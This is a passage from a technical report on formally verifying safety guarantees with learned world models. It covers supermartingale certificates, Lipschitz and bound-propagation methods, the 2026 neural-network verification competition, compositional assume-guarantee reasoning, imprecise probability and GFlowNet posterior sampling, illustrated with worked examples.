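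Such a function is called a reach-avoid supermartingale. With p = 0.95, V must rise from at most 1 to at least 20 before the robot can hit a wall. The probability of this is at most 1/20, by the same argument as for the repair fund. V also can't keep falling by ε forever without becoming negative, so with probability 1 the robot either reaches the charger or arrives at a state where V is at least 20. It therefore reaches the charger safely with probability at least 0.95.

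V and the policy are both neural networks. The output layer of V guarantees that it is never negative, so the verifier only has to check the three conditions in the list. For the starting and unsafe states, it bounds V over whole cells. The Lipschitz constant enters in the third condition, where the verifier checks a stricter inequality at each grid point x:

E[V(next state)] < V(x) − τK, with K = L_V × (L_f × (L_π + 1) + 1)

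τ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. Distance now means the sum of the differences in all coordinates. Moving the state by τ changes the policy's action by at most L_π × τ. The dynamics take both the state and the action as input, so the next state moves by at most L_f × (L_π + 1) × τ. V at the next state can change by up to L_V times that amount, and V at the current state can change by up to L_V × τ, which accounts for the final 1 in K. If L_V, L_f and L_π are 5, 1.2 and 2, K is 23. On a grid with τ = 0.001, V must then fall by more than 0.023 on average at every grid point the verifier checks.

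Training alternates with verification. When the verifier finds a grid point that violates a condition, it adds that point to the training data for the next attempt. Training also penalises large Lipschitz constants, so that verification can use a coarser grid. With a time limit of three hours, Žikelić and colleagues verified success probabilities of 93.3 percent for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1 percent for a pendulum and 90.4 percent for a collision-avoidance task.

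For policies that had received little training, the search for a certificate failed on all three tasks when it had to leave the policy unchanged. It succeeded on two of them when it could also adjust the policy. The method is therefore better at producing a policy that a verifier can approve than at certifying one it is given.

### Smaller constants

Proving a high probability requires a steep certificate V. For p = 0.999999, V has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones, so its Lipschitz constant is very large. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) instead train a network to output the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8.

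The new check is also less wasteful. A change of 0.02 in the logarithm changes V by about 2 percent, whether V is 1 or 1,000. The older check subtracts the same amount everywhere, and that amount must be large enough for the steepest part of V. In one of the paper's examples, where p is 0.9999, the older check would need a grid more than 60 times finer in each dimension, or over 3,600 times as many points in two dimensions.

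The other improvement is a better bound on the Lipschitz constant of a network. They illustrate it with a small ReLU network that computes

f(x, y) = ReLU(4x − y) + 2 × ReLU(y − x)

The usual method multiplies the bounds for each layer. Moving x by 1 changes the two hidden sums by 4 and 1, a total of 5. The largest output weight is 2, so the bound is 5 × 2 = 10. But the weight of 2 applies only to the second hidden unit, whose sum changes by 1. Weighting each unit separately gives a bound of 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6.

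This still ignores that the two units respond to x in opposite directions. ReLU(z) equals half of z plus half of |z|. In the linear half, the effects of 4 and −2 partly cancel and leave 2. The verifier must assume that they add up to 6 only in the |z| half. The average of 2 and 6 is 4, which is the true constant, since f has slope 4 in x whenever only the first unit is active.

With both improvements, Badings and colleagues verified success probabilities of 99.9999 percent on all four of their two-dimensional tasks, in less than three minutes on average. Without them, the same program verified 99.9 percent on the easiest task and 80 percent on two others, and could not verify any probability on the last. In three dimensions, the improved program reached 99.9999 percent on one task and 99.99 percent on another. In four dimensions, it reached 99.99 percent within 90 minutes, but in only five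 of ten attempts. Better constants make higher dimensions feasible, but the number of grid points still grows exponentially with the dimension.

### Pushing a box through a network

A verifier can also bound a network's outputs without a Lipschitz constant. Take the same network f and suppose that x and y can each be anything from 0 to 1. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each unit:

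- 4x − y lies between −1 and 4, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 4.
- y − x lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1.
- The output therefore lies between 0 and 4 + 2 × 1 = 6.

The true maximum is 4, at x = 1 and y = 0. The method gives 6 because it adds the highest values of both units, although one needs a large x and the other a small x.

Linear bound propagation avoids part of this error by keeping track of how each unit depends on the inputs. For sums z between −1 and 4, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line 0.8z + 0.8. For sums between −1 and 1, it is never above 0.5z + 0.5. Substituting these lines into the formula for f gives

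f(x, y) ≤ 0.8 × (4x − y) + 0.8 + (y − x) + 1 = 2.2x + 0.2y + 1.8

This is at most 4.2 on the box. If the specification allows outputs up to 5, linear bounds can prove that the network meets it, but interval bounds can't.

For a limit of 4.1, the verifier has to split the problem. If y is at most x, the second unit outputs 0 and f is exactly 4x − y, which is at most 4. If y is above x, the second unit is active and the same kind of linear bound shows that f is at most 3.2. Together the two cases prove that the maximum is 4. This strategy of bounding, splitting any unresolved cases and bounding again is called branch and bound.

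### Why the sets grow looser

When f is one step of a world model, the computed set becomes the input for the next step. Any excess in the set carries over, and the network may enlarge it. A wider input range also leaves more ReLU units that could be on or off, and the verifier has to bound each of these with a line that lies above the true function.

The computed set can grow even when the network stretches nothing. Suppose each step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees around the origin, and the starting set is an upright square centred there. If the verifier stores sets as upright boxes, the smallest box that contains the rotated square is √2 (about 1.41) times as wide as the original. The next step rotates that box, so the width grows by the same factor at every step. After eight steps the true set is the original square again, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

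The verifier can prevent this by storing the set as a linear function of the starting state, which records the rotation. It can also divide the starting set into smaller pieces, follow each separately and take the union of the results.

A reachable set contains no probabilities. If it includes no harmful states, harm is impossible under the model's assumptions. If it includes some, harm may or may not be possible. To bound the probability of harm, the verifier can leave extreme disturbances out of the reachable set calculation and add a tail bound on their probability, as it did for the cooling hall.

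### Errors in the model

A loose set makes the verifier too cautious, but an error in the model can make it approve something dangerous. Suppose the model's prediction for a single step is off by at most 0.01, and its Lipschitz constant is L. After one step, the predicted and real states differ by at most 0.01. In the next step, the model stretches this difference by a factor of at most L, and there is a new error of up to 0.01. After n steps, the difference is at most

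0.01 × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

For L = 1.1 and 50 steps, this bound is about 11.6, which is useless if the state variables only range from 0 to 1. For L = 1 it is 0.5, and for L = 0.9 it stays below 0.1 however long the system runs. In the hall whose temperature followed 10 + 0.5 × T plus a disturbance, L was 0.5, so an error of a tenth of a degree per hour could never add up to more than 0.2 degrees.

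The formula gives an upper limit, and the real error may be much smaller if the model rarely stretches differences by the full factor. The constant also depends on how distance is measured. The rotation by 45 degrees has a constant of 1 for ordinary distance, but √2 when distance is the larger of the two coordinate differences. Choosing a suitable measure can therefore make a bound useful when it would otherwise be far too loose. A different measure can't help with a chaotic system, because small differences in such a system do grow exponentially. This fits Ammann's view that the approach suits domains without dominant chaotic dynamics.

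When errors are rare and large instead of constant and small, the verifier can use Dalrymple and colleagues' lower bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ on the probability of no error in n steps, where ε is the chance of an error in each step. It can also combine this bound with the Lipschitz calculation. Suppose each prediction is within 0.01 of the truth with probability at least 0.999, given that the earlier ones were. Over 50 steps, all the predictions are within 0.01 with probability at least 0.951, and in that case, if L is 0.9, the total error is below 0.1. A smaller L would lower this limit on the total error without changing the probability.

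### How hard is this for neural networks?

Deciding whether some input in a box makes a ReLU network's output reach a given value is NP-complete. An exact verifier may have to solve a linear program for every pattern of active units, but a yes answer is easy to check because, given the right pattern, the verifier only has to solve one linear program.

No method is likely to avoid a long search on every ReLU network, because a fast verifier for all of them could also quickly determine whether any logical formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c" has a solution. Suppose a formula has m clauses and no variable appears twice in a clause. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1. The example clause gets the score 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The network adds up the scores and subtracts a penalty of m times the distance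 from each input to the nearer of 0 and 1. Rounding an input to 0 or 1 lowers the total score by no more than it reduces the penalty, so the output is highest at some point where all inputs are 0 or 1. The output there equals the number of true clauses. It therefore reaches m if the formula has a solution and otherwise never exceeds m − 1, so checking whether the output can exceed m − 1 determines whether the formula has a solution.

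Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for the same reason. Suppose we add one more ReLU unit that outputs 0 until the total exceeds m − ½. If the formula has no solution, the new network outputs 0 on the whole box, so its Lipschitz constant there is 0. If the formula has a solution, the constant is positive. Programs therefore usually compute an upper bound instead. Badings and colleagues compared their method with LipBaB, a tool that keeps improving its answer until it is exact. Their method took 0.2 seconds, while LipBaB usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a smaller constant.

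Transformers have a further problem, which is that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on an unbounded domain. A self-attention layer replaces each token (a vector that represents a piece of the input) with a weighted average of all tokens. In the simplest version, where tokens are single numbers, the weight of a token is proportional to the exponential of its product with the token being replaced. Take the tokens 0 and 10. For the first token, both products are 0, so both weights are ½ and the new value is 5. If the first token changes to 0.01, the weight of the second rises to about 0.525 and the new value is about 5.25. The output has moved about 25 times as far as the input. With the tokens 0 and 100, the factor for very small changes is about 2,500, and it grows without limit as the second token grows. If the designers keep the tokens within a fixed range, the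 constant is finite but may still be very large.

### What current tools can do

Hardness results concern the worst case, and many useful networks are easier to verify. The best evidence comes from an annual competition for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, which ended in July. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property of the outputs and a time limit. A tool has to prove the property or find an input that violates it.

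The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, about 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. A deliberately simple entry that used linear bounds without splitting produced 544 proofs.

The 94 percent applies to problems that people chose for a competition, and the networks vary enormously in size:

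| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The classifier is larger than the 100-million-parameter network that ARIA wanted its language to handle, but the verifier is asked only whether small changes to one image, sometimes to a single pixel, can change the label. The transformers have only two or three layers, and each pixel may change by at most 1/255 of its range. The drone problem most resembles verifying a world model, because a neural network computes how the drone moves. That network is among the smallest in the competition.

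Most of these problems also involve a single pass through the network, while a world model runs for many steps. With a certificate, a proof about one step can cover all later steps. In the drone problem, for example, the property to check is whether a certificate function decreases from one step to the next. Without a certificate, the exact question over unlimited time is undecidable.

Eight of the thirteen tools also made mistakes, either returning a wrong answer or failing to supply a valid counterexample. One tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug, and even the winner did so once. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they detect a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, note that searching for counterexamples can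 reveal bugs but gives no guarantee when it finds none. Some false proofs may therefore have gone unnoticed.

Rounding adds to the uncertainty. Ladner and colleagues say that inputs very close to the limit can still be classified differently depending on how the computer runs the network. They hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

Checkable proofs would matter more as AI systems write more of the tools. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It had no recorded errors, but checkable proofs would be a better reason to trust its results.

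### Reachable sets fast enough for planning

Engineers used to compute reachable sets after they had finished a controller. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, made the computation fast enough to use during training and while a robot is moving.

DiffReach represents a set of states as c + Az + I, where z ranges over the starting uncertainty, the matrix A records how the current state depends on z, and the interval I covers everything the linear part misses. This keeps the kind of dependence that the upright boxes lost in the rotation example. When a neural network computes the next state or the control signal, the program uses linear bound propagation, but requires the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope. The result again has the form c + Az + I, so the program can pass it on without converting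 it to a box. All the matrices have fixed sizes, so a graphics processor can handle many sets in parallel.

On a randomly initialised network with three hidden layers of 96 units, DiffReach computed reachable sets over ten steps about 100 times faster than a method that propagates bounds through all the steps jointly, though its sets were slightly larger. In another test, dividing the starting set into eight parts reduced the volume of the result from 92 to 28 and increased the computation time from about 2 to 5 milliseconds.

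The largest system tested was a simulated swarm of six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables. Over 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, the computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs, and the computation took 0.2 seconds. A grid with only two cells per variable would have 2⁷² cells, about 5 × 10²¹. The method was less precise on a robot arm with ten joints. In one direction, the computed range for the tip of the arm was nearly twice as wide as the simulated range, and 512 splits reduced this to about 1.4 times. Simulated runs can miss extreme states, so the computed ranges may be closer to the true ones than these ratios indicate.

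The reachable-set computation is differentiable, so a training program can calculate how each network weight affects the size of the set. Shen and Chou add a penalty for large sets to the usual training objective. The resulting models were slightly less accurate but had much smaller reachable sets. A planner can apply the same penalty to the actions it considers. When disturbances were large, this planner succeeded more often than one that used ordinary models and ignored reachable sets. The planner also updated its plan about ten times per second on a real robot arm that pushed a T-shaped object, though that test was only a demonstration.

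Long time spans are still a problem because the computed reachable sets grow faster than the sampled ones. For a quadrotor model that moves in discrete steps, the computed sets had 1.3 times the volume of the sampled ones at the normal horizon and 1.9 times at five times that horizon. For a neural controller in continuous time, the ratio rose from 1.9 to 18.6, and the second figure excludes runs in which the computed set became infinite. Splitting the starting set reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of runs with infinite sets from 42 to 24 percent. Shen and Chou also list contact between objects as a difficulty because it makes motion change abruptly.

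Guarantees based on a learned model's Lipschitz constants and reachable sets apply to the model and not to the robot itself. One suggested remedy is to add a measured bound on the model's error to each reachable set. Conformal prediction can provide such a bound by estimating from past errors how large the next one is likely to be. Its guarantee is statistical, so the widened set would contain the robot's true state only with a certain probability.

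## How must the parts of a model combine so that proofs combine too?

In compositional verification, the verifier proves a property of a whole system from properties of its parts, without building a model of the whole. For thirty interacting halls, it would need thirty proofs and a check of how the halls connect, instead of a search through all their joint states. This works only if the modelling language limits how the parts can affect one another.

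### Three ways to combine models

ARIA's 2024 call for proposals asked for a language in which people could combine models in three ways:

- **Modes.** A system switches between alternative models, at random or because somebody chooses to. A cooling hall might have one model for normal operation and another for maintenance.
- **Parallel systems with a shared interface.** Two systems exist at the same time, and their models must agree on whatever they share. If a hall and a chiller share a water pipe, both models must give the same water temperature where they meet.
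- **Input and output.** The behaviour of one system sets the parameters of another. For example, a weather model could supply the distribution of the hall's disturbances.

When a system switches modes, the proof for the new mode has to cover every state in which the old mode can end. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) applies this to long tasks split into steps, such as crossing a building room by room. Each step has its own neural policy and a supermartingale certificate, which proves a minimum probability of reaching the next region safely. Each certificate covers every starting state in its region, so the minimum probabilities can be multiplied. If each of five steps succeeds with probability at least 0.99, all five succeed with probability at least about 0.951. For twenty steps the bound falls to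 about 0.818, and raising it to 0.95 would require about 0.9974 per step.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Parts that run at the same time can affect one another, so a claim about one part usually holds only under assumptions about the others. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the verifier proves for each part that if the inputs meet an assumption, the outputs meet a guarantee. It then checks that the guarantees imply the assumptions.

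Suppose a chiller supplies a hall with water. T is the hall's temperature and W is the water's. Each hour they change as follows:

- T becomes 0.5 × T + 0.5 × W + h, where the heat h from the machines is between 0 and 8 degrees.
- W becomes 5 + 0.3 × T.

The specification says that the hall must never exceed 30 degrees. The verifier proves one claim about each part:

- Hall: if T is at most 30 and W is at most 14 now, T will be at most 15 + 7 + 8 = 30 in an hour.
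- Chiller: if T is at most 30 now, W will be at most 5 + 9 = 14 in an hour.

The proof for the hall assumes that the water is cold enough, and the proof for the chiller assumes that the hall is. This reasoning is not circular, because each proof uses assumptions about the present to prove a guarantee about the next hour. If both limits hold at the start, they hold after one hour, and therefore after two, and so on.

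Without the delay, circular reasoning can prove something false. Suppose two displays instantly copy each other's reading. For each display, if the input is at most 30, so is the output. Circular reasoning would conclude that both readings are always at most 30, but both could show 1,000 forever. One way to prevent this is to require that each part's output depend only on its state, not on its current input. Such a part is called a Moore machine. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) proposes a framework based on Moore machines.

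A delay isn't enough to prove that something will eventually happen. Two programs may each send a message whenever they receive one from the other, but if both wait to receive one first, neither ever sends a message.

Capucci and Myers give general conditions for combining safety proofs. For each part, every permitted input must take a safe state to a safe state, and the output in every safe state must meet the part's guarantee. For the wiring, the parts' guarantees and the assumption about outside inputs must together imply each part's assumption, and the parts' guarantees must imply the guarantee for the whole. The combined system then has a certificate of the same form, so engineers can use the system as a part of a larger one. They can also prove safety for a simplified machine and transfer the certificate to a detailed one, if the simplified machine correctly tracks the detailed one.

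Guarantees can also have a small probability of failing. Suppose that in each hour, if nothing has failed before, the hall's guarantee fails with probability at most 0.0002 and the chiller's with probability at most 0.0001. The probability that either fails within 24 hours is then at most 24 × 0.0003 = 0.0072. This bound holds even if the failures are related.

### Joining Markov decision processes

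*Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) combines MDPs that follow one another. Each box in a string diagram is an MDP with entrances and exits, and each wire leads from an exit to an entrance. Wires can lead back to earlier boxes and form loops. The algorithm computes the highest possible expected reward. If the reward measures damage, the result is the worst expected damage over everything the operators might do.

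The worst choice in one box depends on what comes after it. Suppose operators can run machines gently or hard during a shift. Running them gently causes £1,000 of damage on average, and the next shift goes ahead with probability 0.9. Running them hard causes £2,000, and the next shift goes ahead with probability 0.5. If the next shift causes £5,000 of damage on average, the expected total is £5,500 for gentle running and £4,500 for hard running, so gentle running is worse. If the next shift causes only £1,000, the totals are £1,900 and £2,500, so hard running is worse. A verifier that checks the first shift alone therefore has to keep both options.

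The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each box, consider every policy that fixes one action per state. For each entrance and exit, compute the probability p of getting from one to the other and the expected reward r collected on the way. Runs that leave by a different exit count as zero.
2. Discard a policy if another has values at least as high for every p and r.
3. Join boxes that follow one another. A route through two boxes has probability p₁ × p₂ and expected reward p₁ × r₂ + r₁ × p₂. If several wires connect the boxes, add up the routes.
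4. For a loop, add up the cases where the system goes round it zero times, once, twice and so on. If a box leads out with probability 0.7 and back to its own entrance with probability 0.2, the system eventually gets out with probability 0.7 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + …) = 0.875. Solving a linear equation gives this sum directly.
5. Once the whole diagram is a single box, choose the policy with the highest reward.

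The third step shows why each box needs probabilities as well as rewards, because the reward in the second box is weighted by the probability that the system reaches it. The method also assumes that the process ends with probability 1 whatever the operators do. Under this assumption, some policy with one fixed action per state achieves the highest reward.

If a box occurs many times, the prototype solves it once and reuses the result. On models of packet transmission with 250,000 states, the prototype took 1 to 3 seconds, while PRISM took 56 to 65 seconds without splitting the models. On a patrol model with 100 million states, the prototype took 22 seconds and PRISM did not finish within the 20-minute limit. When Watanabe and colleagues halved the reuse in similar models, the running time roughly doubled.

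Splitting a model into smaller parts doesn't always make it faster to verify. The prototype also ran out of time when it split the packet models down to single states. It was fast when it kept each batch of packets whole and used PRISM to solve it.

A proof needs sound bounds for every box. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) gives such bounds for the probability of reaching an exit. In one of its examples, one policy reaches two exits with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4, and another reaches them with 0.3 and 0.1, so neither policy is better for both exits. The program computes an inner and an outer approximation of all achievable combinations of exit probabilities, and replaces the box with two much smaller MDPs, one for each approximation. It then joins these small MDPs in place of the original boxes.

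The bounds stay sound through every join, but loops can make them very loose. Suppose a box leads to an exit with a probability between 0.001 and 0.009, and back to its entrance with probability 0.99. The probability of eventually leaving by that exit is then between 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1 and 0.009 / 0.01 = 0.9, so the loop has widened the uncertainty from 0.008 to 0.8. The uncertainty can also disappear, for example when the best policy never enters the uncertain box.

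These methods cover expected rewards and the probability of reaching a state, but not claims such as "the hall keeps returning to Normal forever". *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) addresses such claims. String diagrams also suit tasks that follow one another better than systems that run at the same time, such as the hall and the chiller. Watanabe and colleagues believe a similar method for parallel systems would have to record much more about each part.

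### Adding up Lyapunov functions

Capucci and Myers combine Lyapunov functions for systems that change continuously. A Lyapunov function is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and it falls as the system moves. If the system has inputs, they may make the function rise, but only by a limited amount.

Let V₁ measure how far a hall is from its target temperature, and V₂ how far a chiller is from its own target. Suppose the verifier has proved these bounds separately:

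- V₁ changes at a rate of at most 0.5 × V₂ − V₁.
- V₂ changes at a rate of at most 0.3 × V₁ − V₂.

The sum V₁ + V₂ then changes at a rate of at most −0.7 × V₁ − 0.5 × V₂, which is negative except at the target, so the sum is a Lyapunov function for the combined system and both parts return to their targets. Capucci and Myers use the term "slack" for the allowance for one part's influence on another. Slacks add up as parts combine, and the proof works as long as they don't cancel all of the decay.

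If the 0.3 were 1.5, the plain sum would fail, because the coefficient of V₁ in the bound on its rate would be −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. But V₁ + 0.6 × V₂ would still work, with a rate of at most −0.1 × V₁ − 0.1 × V₂. So a failed sum doesn't prove that the system is unstable, and rescaling one part's function may make the sum work. If the 0.3 were 2.5, no weighted sum would work.

The paper is purely theoretical and leaves practical tools to future work. A planned extension of the framework to supermartingale certificates would cover many more probabilistic specifications.

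### Why probability and choice are hard to combine

ARIA wanted one language for both probability and nondeterminism. Gordon Plotkin showed that no fixed rule for turning a random draw between sets of options into a set of distributions can meet some natural conditions. This is a problem for the obvious design, which would define probability and nondeterminism separately and combine them with such a rule. Varacca and Winskel presented Plotkin's counterexample in 2006, and *Don't Try This at Home* (2018) gives a version of it.

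Toss a fair coin. On heads, somebody picks a or b, and on tails, somebody picks c or d. The rule has to turn this into a set of distributions over the four outcomes. Relabelling the outcomes before or after applying the rule should give the same result. If there is no real randomness, the rule shouldn't add any, and if there is no real choice, it shouldn't add that either. These conditions contradict each other:

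1. Relabel c as a, and d as b. Both sides of the coin now offer a or b, so the coin seems irrelevant, and the only permitted results are "certainly a" and "certainly b". Before the relabelling, each distribution must therefore have put all its probability on a and c, or all of it on b and d.
2. Relabel c as b, and d as a. By the same argument, each distribution must have put all its probability on a and d, or all of it on b and c. Together with step 1, this means that each distribution gives a single outcome with certainty.
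3. Relabel b as a, and d as c. Nobody has a real choice any more, and the coin gives a or c with probability ½ each. But relabelling can't turn a certain outcome into a fair coin toss.

The mistake is treating the coin as irrelevant. Someone who sees the coin can pick a on heads and b on tails, which produces a fair mixture of the two. Credal sets avoid the contradiction because they include all such mixtures.

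With credal sets, the order of unrelated steps can also change the answer. Suppose a valve is stuck open or shut, and nobody knows which. A fair coin then decides whether hot or cold water flows. Harm occurs if hot water meets an open valve or cold water meets a shut one. The probability of harm is ½ whether the valve is open or shut. But if the coin toss comes first in the model and the valve's position is left undetermined until afterwards, the position may depend on which water flows. The probability of harm can then be anything from 0 to 1, although neither step uses the other's result.

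*Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) shows that any language with ordinary rules for rearranging programs has this difficulty. The rules let us swap unrelated steps, delete steps whose results are unused, and move a step that begins both branches of an "if" to before the "if". We can therefore move the valve step after the coin and copy it into both branches. The copies then look like separate unknowns, and we can move both back to the front. The model now has one valve for hot water and another for cold water, so it no longer gives the exact answer of ½.

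The solution is to name each unknown. Two steps that use the same name refer to the same unknown, such as the condition of a particular valve, wherever they appear in the program. A model becomes a function that returns a single probability distribution for each setting of its named unknowns. When two models combine, the language keeps their names separate so that unrelated unknowns don't merge. A verifier can still compute a credal set at the end by considering all possible distributions over the settings.

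Liell-Cock and Staton prove that this final set is never larger than the one produced by combining credal sets at every step, and it can be smaller. They also give rules for treating programs as equal, and prove that any further rule would equate programs with different credal sets or stop programs from combining properly.

A drawback of names is that each extra yes-or-no unknown doubles the number of settings. The language in the paper also has no loops. *Programme Discussion Report* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes an ARIA workshop where participants considered combining named unknowns with a method for computing posteriors. They left open how to implement the names and whether they would help in practice.

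### A posterior can link independent parts

When the parts of a model are random, the wiring must also specify how their random events are related. In Capucci and Myers's framework, for instance, combining two random machines in parallel treats their next steps as independent. The steps may be independent within every theory and still be dependent after averaging over the posterior on theories.

Suppose a safety system fails only if two parts both fail. Under one theory, with posterior weight 0.01, each part fails with probability 0.1. Under the other, with posterior weight 0.99, each part fails with probability 0.0001. The failures are independent within each theory.

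| | Weight | One given part fails | Both parts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad theory | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Good theory | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Average | | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |

Multiplying the averages for the two parts gives about 0.0000012, but the correct probability that both fail is about 83 times higher. If the limit were one in 100,000, a verifier that multiplied the averages would approve a system whose probability of failure is ten times the limit. With three such parts, the product would be too low by a factor of about 7,500.

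This is because one part's failure is strong evidence for the bad theory. It raises that theory's weight from 0.01 to 0.91 and the other part's probability of failure to about 0.09.

The verifier therefore has to combine the proofs within each theory and average afterwards. The theory acts like a named unknown that both parts share. As with the two pumps that one power cut might stop, if the verifier has only the average for each part, its best sound upper bound is 0.0011, which is 11 times the true value.

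The same mistake can happen when one box appears many times in a string diagram. If the box's failure probability is unknown, every copy still shares the same value, so the verifier can't average over it separately for each copy.

Combining within each theory takes more work, because every theory needs its own combined proof. The verifier can average each part separately if the posterior treats the parts' unknowns as independent, but data can make them dependent. For example, a log may show that one of two filters is clogged without showing which. Learning that one filter is clean would then imply that the other is clogged.

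### What if there are no clean interfaces?

Real systems often lack the clear boundaries in these examples. Two halls may share a power supply, a maintenance team and a wall that leaks heat, and perhaps nobody has written down what each hall requires of the other. One response is to have a program infer the contracts, which are the assumptions and guarantees that connect the parts.

For the hall and chiller, this takes only a little algebra. If the hall may now reach 35 degrees, its proof works when 17.5 + 0.5 × W + 8 is at most 35, so the water can be at most 19 degrees. If the hall stays within its limit, the chiller's water never exceeds 5 + 0.3 × 35 = 15.5 degrees. Any water limit from 15.5 to 19 degrees is therefore a valid contract. Choosing 19 leaves the most freedom to replace the chiller later. If the hall's limit were 28 degrees, the hall would need water of at most 12 degrees,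 but the chiller could guarantee only 13.4, so no contract of this kind would exist.

For more complicated parts, a program can guess an assumption and improve it. If the hall can overheat under the assumed water limit, the assumption is too weak. If the chiller can break the limit, either the assumption is stronger than necessary or the whole system is unsafe, and the program can examine the counterexample to find out which. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) cites several methods for learning assumptions automatically, including probabilistic ones. However, Watanabe and colleagues point out that an earlier assume-guarantee method for parallel probabilistic systems can't always find the contracts itself, though they say experts often have a good idea of what the contracts should be.

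Contract inference can't find an influence that the model omits, such as the leaking wall, but a contract can include a margin for one. With water at 15.5 degrees, the hall stays within 35 degrees even if h rises from 8 to 9.75, so the proof still holds if a leak adds at most 1.75 degrees per hour. The parts don't have to be isolated, as long as somebody can bound how strongly they affect one another.

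When parts are very tightly coupled, the contract between them may be as complicated as the parts themselves, in which case splitting them saves no work. Engineers can then treat those parts as one component and look for a simpler boundary elsewhere.

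## What can a neural posterior sampler give a verifier?

Every requirement so far concerns a single world model, but many models usually fit the data engineers have. Dalrymple and colleagues want a neural posterior sampler to supply these models so that a verifier can analyse each one. The generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is one kind of network designed for this.

### Building a theory piece by piece

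Suppose a hall keeps overheating, and the engineers suspect a clogged filter, a worn pump or both. A theory lists which of these two affects the temperature, so there are four theories. The engineers can calculate a weight for each one by multiplying its prior probability by the probability that it gives to the data. Dividing a weight by the sum of all the weights, Z, gives the posterior probability:

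| Theory | Weight | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 0.4 |
| Filter only | 3 | 0.3 |
| Pump only | 1 | 0.1 |
| Both | 2 | 0.2 |

Adding up four weights is easy, but a realistic problem may have more theories than any computer can list. A GFlowNet learns to sample theories in proportion to their weights without listing them.

The network starts with an empty theory. At each step it either adds a link or stops, and the probabilities it assigns to its options are called forward probabilities. The theory "both" can arise in two ways, because either link can be added first. The designers therefore also choose a backward probability for each link, which is the probability that it was added last. Here each is ½.

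The trajectory balance condition applies to every sequence of steps that ends in a finished theory x with weight R(x):

Z × (product of the forward probabilities) = R(x) × (product of the backward probabilities)

In the example there are five sequences, and Z is 10:

| Steps | Forward probabilities | Weight × backward probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0.4 | 4 |
| Filter, stop | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 | 3 |
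| Pump, stop | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 1 |
| Filter, pump, stop | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 | 2 × ½ = 1 |
| Pump, filter, stop | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 2 × ½ = 1 |

Each product in the middle column, multiplied by 10, equals the number to its right, so the condition holds everywhere. The network draws "both" with probability 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which is exactly its posterior probability.

This works for any set of theories. The backward probabilities of all the sequences that end in the same theory x sum to 1, so adding up the equations for these sequences shows that Z times the probability of drawing x equals R(x). Adding up over all theories then shows that Z is the sum of the weights, so the probability of drawing x is R(x)/Z, the posterior probability. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) points out that only one set of forward probabilities achieves this for fixed backward probabilities.

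*Trajectory balance* (Malkin and colleagues, 2022) turned the condition into a training loss, the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. If the network stops at once with probability 0.5 and its estimate of Z is 10, the two sides are 5 and 4, and the loss for that sequence is about 0.05. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the forward probabilities and the estimate of Z.

The proof needs the condition to hold on every sequence, including those the network never produces. Suppose a badly trained network never adds the pump link first. It draws "neither" with probability 0.5, "filter only" with 0.375 and "both" with 0.125, and its estimate of Z is 8. The condition holds exactly on all three sequences it produces, so its loss on its own draws is zero, even though it never draws "pump only". *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025)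 addresses failures of this kind by training a second sampler to look for sequences where the first has a high loss.

### Sampling causal graphs

*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known application of this method to theories. Each theory is a directed graph in which an arrow between two variables means that the first influences the second. The network starts from a graph with no arrows and adds one at a time, leaving out any that would close a loop. There are 25 loop-free graphs on three variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten.

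Deleu and colleagues trained their network with a local condition that compares two graphs differing by one arrow. It requires the following two products to be equal:

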